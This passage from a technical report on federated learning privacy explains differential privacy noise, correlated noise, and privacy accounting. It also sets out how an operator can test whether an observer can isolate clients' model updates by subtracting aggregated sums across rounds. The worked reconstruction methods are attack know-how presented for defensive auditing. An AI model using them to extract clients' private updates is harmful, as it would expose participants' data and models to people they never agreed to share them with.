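*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting protection with a single number, μ = 1/σ. Telling D from D′ is no easier than telling whether one measurement came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The best possible attacker guesses correctly 69% of the time if μ is 1 and 93% if μ is 3. A μ of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 when δ is 0.00001.

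Noise protects much less without clipping. In synthetic tests, *Gradient Disaggregation* overcame more noise when it used more of the model's parameters, because each parameter added evidence about who took part. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, which limits the total evidence regardless of the model's size.

### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, the server adds noise to the sum of the clients' updates before sending out the next global model. This protects clients from each other and from eavesdroppers, but the server keeps the exact sums and can still run So and colleagues' attack. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its update on its own. In distributed differential privacy, as Mehmood and colleagues describe it, each client adds a small share of the noise, and the server sees only the sum of the noisy updates because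 of secure aggregation.

Suppose 100 clients take part and the required standard deviation is 10.

| Who adds noise | Noise in each upload | Noise in the next global model's sum | What the server sees under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 0 | 10 | The exact sum |
| Each client separately | 10 | 100 | The sum with noise of 100 |
| Clients in shares | 1 | 10 | The sum with noise of 10 |

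If 100 clients each add an independent share of noise with standard deviation 1, the total noise has standard deviation 10, because variances add. Adding noise in shares therefore damages the model far less than local noise, where each client adds the full amount. However, it depends on secure aggregation, because anyone who can read a single upload sees it with only a tenth of the intended noise.

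Clients that drop out take their shares of the noise with them, and colluding clients can tell the server what theirs were. If up to a third of the clients might drop out or collude, each client has to raise the variance of its share by half. When nobody drops out, the standard deviation of the total noise is 22% higher than it needs to be. Because secure aggregation works with whole numbers, clients draw their noise from a whole-number version of the Gaussian distribution.

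### Why fixed noise wears off

If 40 clients have updates that never change, and 8 are chosen at random each round, each participant can add independent noise of variance s² to every entry of its update. This noise affects the server's least-squares solution in the same way as independent drift. After R rounds, with R well above 40, the server's estimate of each client's update has an error variance of about 48s²/R per entry.

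| Rounds | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.49s |
| 500 | 0.31s |
| 2,000 | 0.15s |

After 500 rounds, the error in the estimate of a client's update is less than a third of one client's noise. If the server could read every upload, it could average about 100 from each client and reduce the error to a tenth of that noise. Secure aggregation therefore makes the error only about three times as large.

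A client can't prevent this by reusing the same noise, because subtracting one of its contributions from another would cancel the noise and reveal exactly how its update had changed.

Real updates drift over time, which limits how long averaging helps. Noise also alters the global model, so clients start from a different model each round and return more varied updates. But a server can remove both obstacles by sending out the same model every time.

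### Privacy loss over a whole training run

To allow for averaging, the accounting treats all the noisy sums from a training run as one result. If a client joins k rounds, its data can affect k sums. Suppose each of these can move by up to 2ζ. Together they can move by √k · 2ζ, by Pythagoras' theorem, so with independent noise the guarantee for the whole run is

μ = √k / σ

A client that takes part in 100 rounds needs ten times as much noise per round as one that takes part once, the same factor by which averaging 100 measurements reduces noise.

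For the 40 clients above, the least-squares attack comes close to the theoretical limit. Suppose a client joins 100 of the 500 rounds, and the attacker wants to know which of two possible updates the client has. If the distance between the two updates equals s, the least-squares attack identifies the right one about 95% of the time. No attack on the sums can exceed 96%, even if the attacker knows every other client's update.

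The limit holds for any attack because of a property called post-processing. Once the noisy sums satisfy the guarantee, no calculation on them can weaken it unless it uses the private data again. This applies to least squares, gradient inversion and methods not yet invented. Pillutla and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise gives the same guarantee when each round's model depends on earlier noisy results. The guarantee therefore covers a server that alters the models it sends out, provided the clients add the noise themselves and enough of their shares reach the sum.

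Results outside the accounting, such as exact accuracy figures that clients send to the server, have no such protection.

Operators also have to be careful about taking credit for random selection. For training on random batches, *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* gives a sufficient noise level of

σ ≥ c · q√(T log(1/δ)) / ε

where q is the fraction selected, T is the number of steps and c is a constant. Selecting a smaller fraction reduces the noise needed, but such formulas assume that the attacker doesn't know who was selected. A server with the participation matrix does know. If a fifth of the clients join each of 500 rounds, q√T is 4.5, while √k is 10, so an operator who wrongly relied on secret selection could add less than half the noise required. Bienstock and colleagues don't use this reduction, since its assumptions often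 don't suit federated learning.

### Correlated noise

The global model accumulates the noise from every round. Matrix mechanisms reduce this build-up by making later noise cancel part of the earlier noise. In a simple version that Pillutla and colleagues analyse, round t adds

zₜ − λzₜ₋₁

where each z is fresh noise and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the first round adds 10, the second round subtracts 9 and adds fresh noise of its own.

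The noise also cancels for an observer who adds successive rounds together, so the fresh noise has to be larger to give the same guarantee. With 100 rounds, updates clipped to length 1, clients that each take part once, and μ = 1, independent noise has a standard deviation of 2 in each round and 20 in the final total. With λ = 0.9, the standard deviations are about 6.2 and 6.5. Each round's sum is about three times as noisy, which also hinders anyone who subtracts consecutive global models, but the final model has only about a third of the noise.

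The advantage depends on how often clients take part. If a client joined all 100 rounds, this pattern would leave about 30% more noise in the final model than independent noise would. Operators who use correlated noise therefore usually space each client's rounds far apart. This is easy with a million phones, but with 40 clients and 8 per round, the gap can't be longer than five rounds.

The method is simplest when a trusted server generates and stores the noise. In the distributed version, the next round has different clients, who can't subtract the earlier noise because they never saw it. Bienstock and colleagues solve this with secret sharing. Each client splits its noise into shares for the other participants, who re-encode the shares and pass them to the next round's clients. Those clients combine old and new noise in the required proportions, and the server can reconstruct only the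 noisy sum.

In tests with 40 clients per round, the method was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate at next-word prediction on text from the programming site Stack Overflow than the best earlier distributed method at the same ε, which used fresh noise each round. The method's accuracy was close to that of training in which a trusted server adds the noise. On a collection of handwritten characters, the gain was about 4 points. Training on Stack Overflow ran for up to 2,052 rounds, with at least 342 rounds between a client's appearances, so no client joined more than six times.

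With 64 clients per round on Stack Overflow, the most accurate pattern of correlations required up to 4.68 GB of communication per client each round, compared with 16.2 MB for ordinary secure aggregation. A simpler pattern required 25.1 MB and was only slightly less accurate, which makes it the better choice for phones.

### The cost in accuracy

The accuracy lost at a given ε depends heavily on how many clients share the noise. Suppose each client joins 100 rounds, its updates have a maximum length of 1, and the operator wants μ = 1 with independent noise. The noise added to the sum then needs a standard deviation of 20 in every entry. Averaging over 800 clients reduces this to 0.025, but averaging over 8 reduces it only to 2.5, which is more than the maximum length of a client's entire update. Reducing ε from 4.4 to 1, which counts as strong privacy, would require nearly four times as much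 noise. Strong client-level privacy is therefore realistic for large phone populations but mostly impractical for a small group of hospitals.

Reported results are consistent with strong noise greatly reducing accuracy. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), noisy training on share prices gave almost random predictions. The researchers didn't calculate ε or δ, so it is unclear how much privacy the noise provided. The loss of accuracy can also differ between groups. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, a lower ε made a classifier for high blood pressure less accurate overall, and its results worsened more for people without the condition than for people with it.

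Some methods preserve accuracy by adding less noise or none. *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary clipping and noise with a variant that instead penalises certain models during training. Ordinary noise greatly reduced what an attacker could reconstruct from intercepted gradients, but it also reduced accuracy moderately. The variant kept its accuracy but did not stop the attack.

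In *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026), clients add noise only to selected layers of a neural network. At the same stated privacy level, this gave relative accuracy gains of 25% and 6% over two rival methods. But the layers without noise still depend on the client's data, and anyone who reads the upload gets them exactly. The method is designed to protect single records and assumes a trusted server, so the results provide little evidence on whether it prevents client-model reconstruction.

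### Noise in device counts, or no counts at all

If a server can't link clients across rounds, device analytics can help it work out who took part. *Gradient Disaggregation* suggests adding differential privacy to these metrics, collecting fewer of them or none, but warns that these measures could make federated systems harder to manage.

Exact timestamps are the most dangerous entries in a participation record because they can reveal the participation matrix directly. Removing them still leaves the participation counts. Small errors in the counts aren't enough to stop the attack, because an attacker can penalise participation patterns that fit the counts badly instead of ruling out every pattern that contradicts one. Collecting the counts less often didn't stop the attack in the tests either, because more rounds made up for it.

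Differential privacy requires enough noise to hide a device's whole count. If a device reports a weekly count between 0 and 10, noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives μ = 1 for that report. The noisy report is nearly useless for diagnosing that device, but averages over many devices remain accurate. With 10,000 phones, the average is off by about 0.1. With 300 factory machines, it is off by about 0.6, which could hide a real change in how often they train. If each device reports for 50 weeks, each report would need seven times as much noise to keep the same total protection.

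Secure aggregation also helps here, because the 300 machines can split the noise between them. If the total noise is 10, the average is off by only about 0.03. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) combines secure aggregation with noise designed for many related totals at once, and needs no trusted collector as long as most participants are honest. An operator could use such a system to ask how many devices of each model trained more than five times in a week, without receiving any device's count.

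Operators collect these metrics to make sure training doesn't drain batteries or slow devices, and to find the cause when it does. Noisy totals can show that a software release doubled the amount of training, but they can't identify one faulty phone. Devices could partly make up for this by keeping a private count and refusing to train beyond a daily limit. When an owner complains, support staff could ask for that device's log. If the operator collects nothing, a fault in only one phone model could go unnoticed until its owners complain.

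## Testing a deployment for this leak

An operator can test for this leak by running the observer's calculation and comparing the recovered updates with the true ones for test clients, whose updates it knows. The operator can use records of which clients joined each round to work out which ones an observer could isolate if updates never changed. The test clients then show how much the changes in updates between rounds protect clients.

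### List what each observer holds

The operator first lists everyone who could see successive global models. For each observer, it records which rounds they see, whether they know who took part and how clients are weighted, and whose updates they already have. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems* (Cartmell and Williams, 2026) considers an honest-but-curious server, a malicious client and an external eavesdropper. The operator should add its own staff to this list. *Gradient Disaggregation* considers an attacker who can read a company's servers and has limited influence over when the global model changes. Observers who might collude, such as the server and one client, also need a joint entry.

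Staff with incomplete logs may still be able to work out which clients took part in each round. In synthetic tests with 128 clients and 256 rounds, *Gradient Disaggregation* recovered 97% of the participation matrix with half of the device counts missing, but only 3% with nine-tenths missing. Over 1,024 rounds, it recovered 99% even with nine-tenths missing.

### Build the participation matrix

The matrix must show whose updates entered each sum, which can differ from the list of clients the server selected. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2026), one of four users drops out and the other three obtain the sum of their own inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for collaborative learning, describes a design in which the remaining clients encrypt a zero for the missing one, so the sum again includes only the remaining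 clients' updates.

Suppose clients 1 to 4 have constant updates of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, and all count equally.

| Round | Selected | Included in the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.5 |

The first three rounds don't reveal any single client's update, because clients 1 and 2 always appear together, as do clients 3 and 4. In round 4, client 2 drops out. Subtracting round 2's sum from round 4's gives client 1's update, 0.4. Subtracting that from round 1's sum gives client 2's update, 0.1.

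A tester who used the "Selected" column would see two intact pairs and miss the leak. Comparing the sums can catch this mistake. Rounds 3 and 4 have the same selected clients but different sums, which suggests an unrecorded dropout if updates are otherwise stable.

If the server weights clients by dataset size and the sizes stay constant, zeros and ones are enough. If the sizes change, the tester should enter each client's number of examples, because even two clients who always take part together can become separable. Suppose they have 100 and 300 examples, and the first then grows to 200 without its update changing much. The weighted sum changes by about 100 times that client's update. A server that sees the total number of examples rise by 100 can divide the change in the sum by 100 to recover the update, although it may not know which client it belongs to. The guarantee that So and colleagues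 give for fixed groups assumes equal weights, so it doesn't cover this case.

### Find the clients an observer can isolate

To apply the row-space condition to a client, the tester computes the rank of the matrix, adds a row with a one for that client and zeros elsewhere, and computes the rank again. If the rank hasn't risen, the observer can isolate the client.

In the example, the matrix for the first three rounds has rank 2, and adding a row for any one client raises the rank to 3. Including round 4 makes the rank 3. Adding a row for client 1 or 2 then leaves it at 3, so both clients are exposed, while adding a row for client 3 or 4 raises it to 4.

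The same test works for groups, with a one for each member. Clients 3 and 4 pass individually, but the observer can isolate their total, so each is hidden only in a group of two. A federation of 30 clients has about a billion possible groups, but only about 32,000 have four or fewer members, so a computer can easily check all of those.

The tester should repeat this for each observer. If client 3 colludes with the server, the server knows client 3's update, so the tester adds that client's row to the matrix permanently. Client 4 then fails the test as well. Simulating the remaining rounds with realistic dropout rates also helps, because a federation that passes today can fail after one more absence.

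### Measure drift and predict the error

Next, the operator should set up test clients with data similar to that of real clients. These clients should train with the production settings and save every update. The operator then measures the norm of each update, how much each client's updates change over the rounds an observer would combine, and whether different clients' updates change in the same direction.

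Suppose each client's update in the example varies independently each round around its usual value, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimate for client 1 is a sum of three updates minus a sum of two, so it contains five independent variations. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √5, or about 0.11, which is 28% of client 1's update.

The estimate for client 2 contains seven variations, so its error is about 0.13, which is larger than the update itself. Least squares on all four rounds reduces the two errors only to about 0.107 and 0.114. The attendance test flags both clients, but the observer learns much more about client 1.

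In general, if an estimate multiplies round t's sum by wₜ, and Kₜ clients took part, the standard deviation of its error is

τ · √(Σ wₜ² Kₜ)

where τ is the standard deviation for one client in one round. This formula requires independent variations. If changes accumulate instead, the gap between rounds matters too. With independent changes of 0.05 per round, clients 3 and 4 alone would add an error of 0.5 if the two rounds were 50 rounds apart.

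### Run the reconstruction on test clients

Because real drift may not follow either pattern, the tester should also run the attack. The experiment by So and colleagues is a good one to follow. The tester records the true updates, solves for them using the sums from a later stretch of training, and divides each squared error by the squared length of the true update, so that a guess of zero scores 1.

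The tester should look at every client's score, because an average can hide an exposed client. In the example, simple subtraction would give a score of about 0.08 for client 1 and 1.75 for client 2. The average is 0.91, which looks like a failed attack even though the observer has a fair estimate of client 1's update.

An operator can test for this leak in a live federation by adding test clients and reconstructing only their updates. For each test client, it calculates the multipliers that isolate that client's update and applies only those to the sums. A separate simulation should keep the global model fixed for several rounds to show what a server could learn by departing from the protocol.

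### False reassurance

Testing one round at a time will miss this leak. Every round in the example includes at least two clients, so each round passes when tested alone.

Testing only early in training can also mislead, because updates usually change quickly then, which can make them harder to recover from successive global models. However, *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that recovering images from an update is often easiest at that stage. A tester who runs the two steps together might therefore see update recovery fail early in training and image recovery fail later. It is better to test each step separately, both early and late, and to give the image attack the client's true update.

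Failed image recovery doesn't show that a client's model is safe. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, tested nine attacks and found that none could effectively recover private data in realistic federated training, even without defences. *SoK* (2024), a study of gradient leakage, explains part of the difficulty. The researchers scored how much recovered images differed from the originals, and considered images unrecognisable above 0.1. When a client trained on four small photographs, the score was 0.019 after one local step and 0.252 after eight.

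Later attacks can succeed where earlier ones failed. On images of lung and colon tissue, with 12 local steps, the method by Fan and colleagues reached a PSNR of 13.6 dB, compared with 10.4 dB for the best earlier attack they tested. Volunteers found a strong match in 20.4% of the new method's reconstructions of such images and 0.35% of the earlier attack's.

The server-side attacks in these studies start from an update or gradient the attacker already has, so their failure is no evidence that an observer can't obtain it. A competitor who wants a company's local model doesn't need to recover any of the company's images.

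### False alarms

Full rank is a false alarm if drift is large enough to ruin the estimates.

*Gradient Disaggregation* shows that the result can depend sharply on local training. In its tests with a changing global model, 100 clients trained for 200 rounds at a learning rate of 0.001. The table pools results across dataset sizes, batch sizes and numbers of passes, and groups them by the resulting number of local steps.

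| Local steps per round | Share of the participation matrix recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

The true matrix would almost certainly have full rank in all these cases. The percentages measure recovery of attendance, not of updates, so a server that already has the attendance list might still be able to roughly estimate the updates at 64 steps. The cutoff will differ for other models and learning rates.

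A false alarm can later become a real leak when the operator lowers the learning rate or training settles, so the tester should measure drift again at those points. Large drift also doesn't rule out attacks, such as PROLIN, that infer a single fact about a client.

### Published audit tools

No audit tool published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether an observer can separate clients by combining sums from different rounds. The closest is LeakPro, an open-source program that runs privacy attacks and produces a risk report. Its federated test tries to reconstruct a client's data from the global model and client updates, according to Ecosyste.ms' *LeakPro* entry. This is the step after client-model reconstruction, so an operator could give LeakPro the updates reconstructed for test clients to see how much data those updates reveal.

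Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, funded the tool's development. According to Vinnova's *LEAKPRO* page, the first project ended in November 2025. A second, described on the agency's *LEAKPRO II* page, runs until November 2027.

Other tools check for active attacks. In *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), the server has every client compute a checksum of the gradient that a small test batch produces on the current global model. In the paper's tests, this caught every model-altering attack that the gradient could reveal, with almost no false alarms. *Hear No Evil* (2025) has clients check the model's parameters for suspicious changes before they train. Neither method can detect an observer who stores correct global models and compares them later.

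### Choose a defence and test again

The table lists the defences that address each observer and setting. A deployment may have several observers at once, so more than one row may apply.

| Observer and setting | Defences | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on unencrypted connections | Transport encryption | Everything the server and clients can see |
| Server that receives individual updates | Secure aggregation | Sums from many rounds |
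| Honest-but-curious server, small federation of known clients | Fixed groups, or model encryption if no client will help the server | Group totals, or attacks by clients |
| Honest-but-curious server, large phone population | Secure aggregation, few rounds per phone, and noise added in shares | Some loss of accuracy |
| Server without an attendance list but with device counts | Noisy totals across devices, or no counts | Attendance records in other logs |
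| Client that joins every round | Fixed groups, noise, or a model that stays encrypted during training | Group totals, or any models released for inspection |
| Staff with stored global models | Fixed groups, noise added before storage, and restricted access | Exact sums, if the server keeps them |
| Server that alters or repeats models, or splits groups | Client checks on models and group lists, and noise added by clients | Altered models that pass the checks |
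| Server that colludes with clients | Larger fixed groups, and noise with an allowance for colluders | Any group with only one honest member |

The operator should repeat the test after choosing a defence. With fixed pairs in the four-client example, the server would leave client 1 out of round 4 when client 2 dropped out. The sum would then cover only clients 3 and 4, and the rank would stay at 2.

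If the operator relied on noise instead, each participant would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to make the error for client 1 as large as that client's update. But over 25 repeats of the same four rounds, with fresh noise and independent drift each time, averaging would reduce that error from 0.4 to 0.08. The test must therefore cover the whole planned training run. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) offers guidance on dividing a privacy budget among many rounds.

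The operator should measure accuracy in the same test. On the public benchmark Texas 100, *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* found that noise either lowered accuracy moderately and left some leakage, or stopped the leakage and lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

Separate audits can check whether the software adds noise correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes one for federated averaging that inserts artificial random updates, called canaries, into every round. The auditor measures how strongly the canaries show up in the noisy results. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) combines the evidence from canaries over a whole training run, which suits a leak that builds up over many rounds. Such audits can show that the noise is too weak, but passing one doesn't prove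 that the noise is strong enough.
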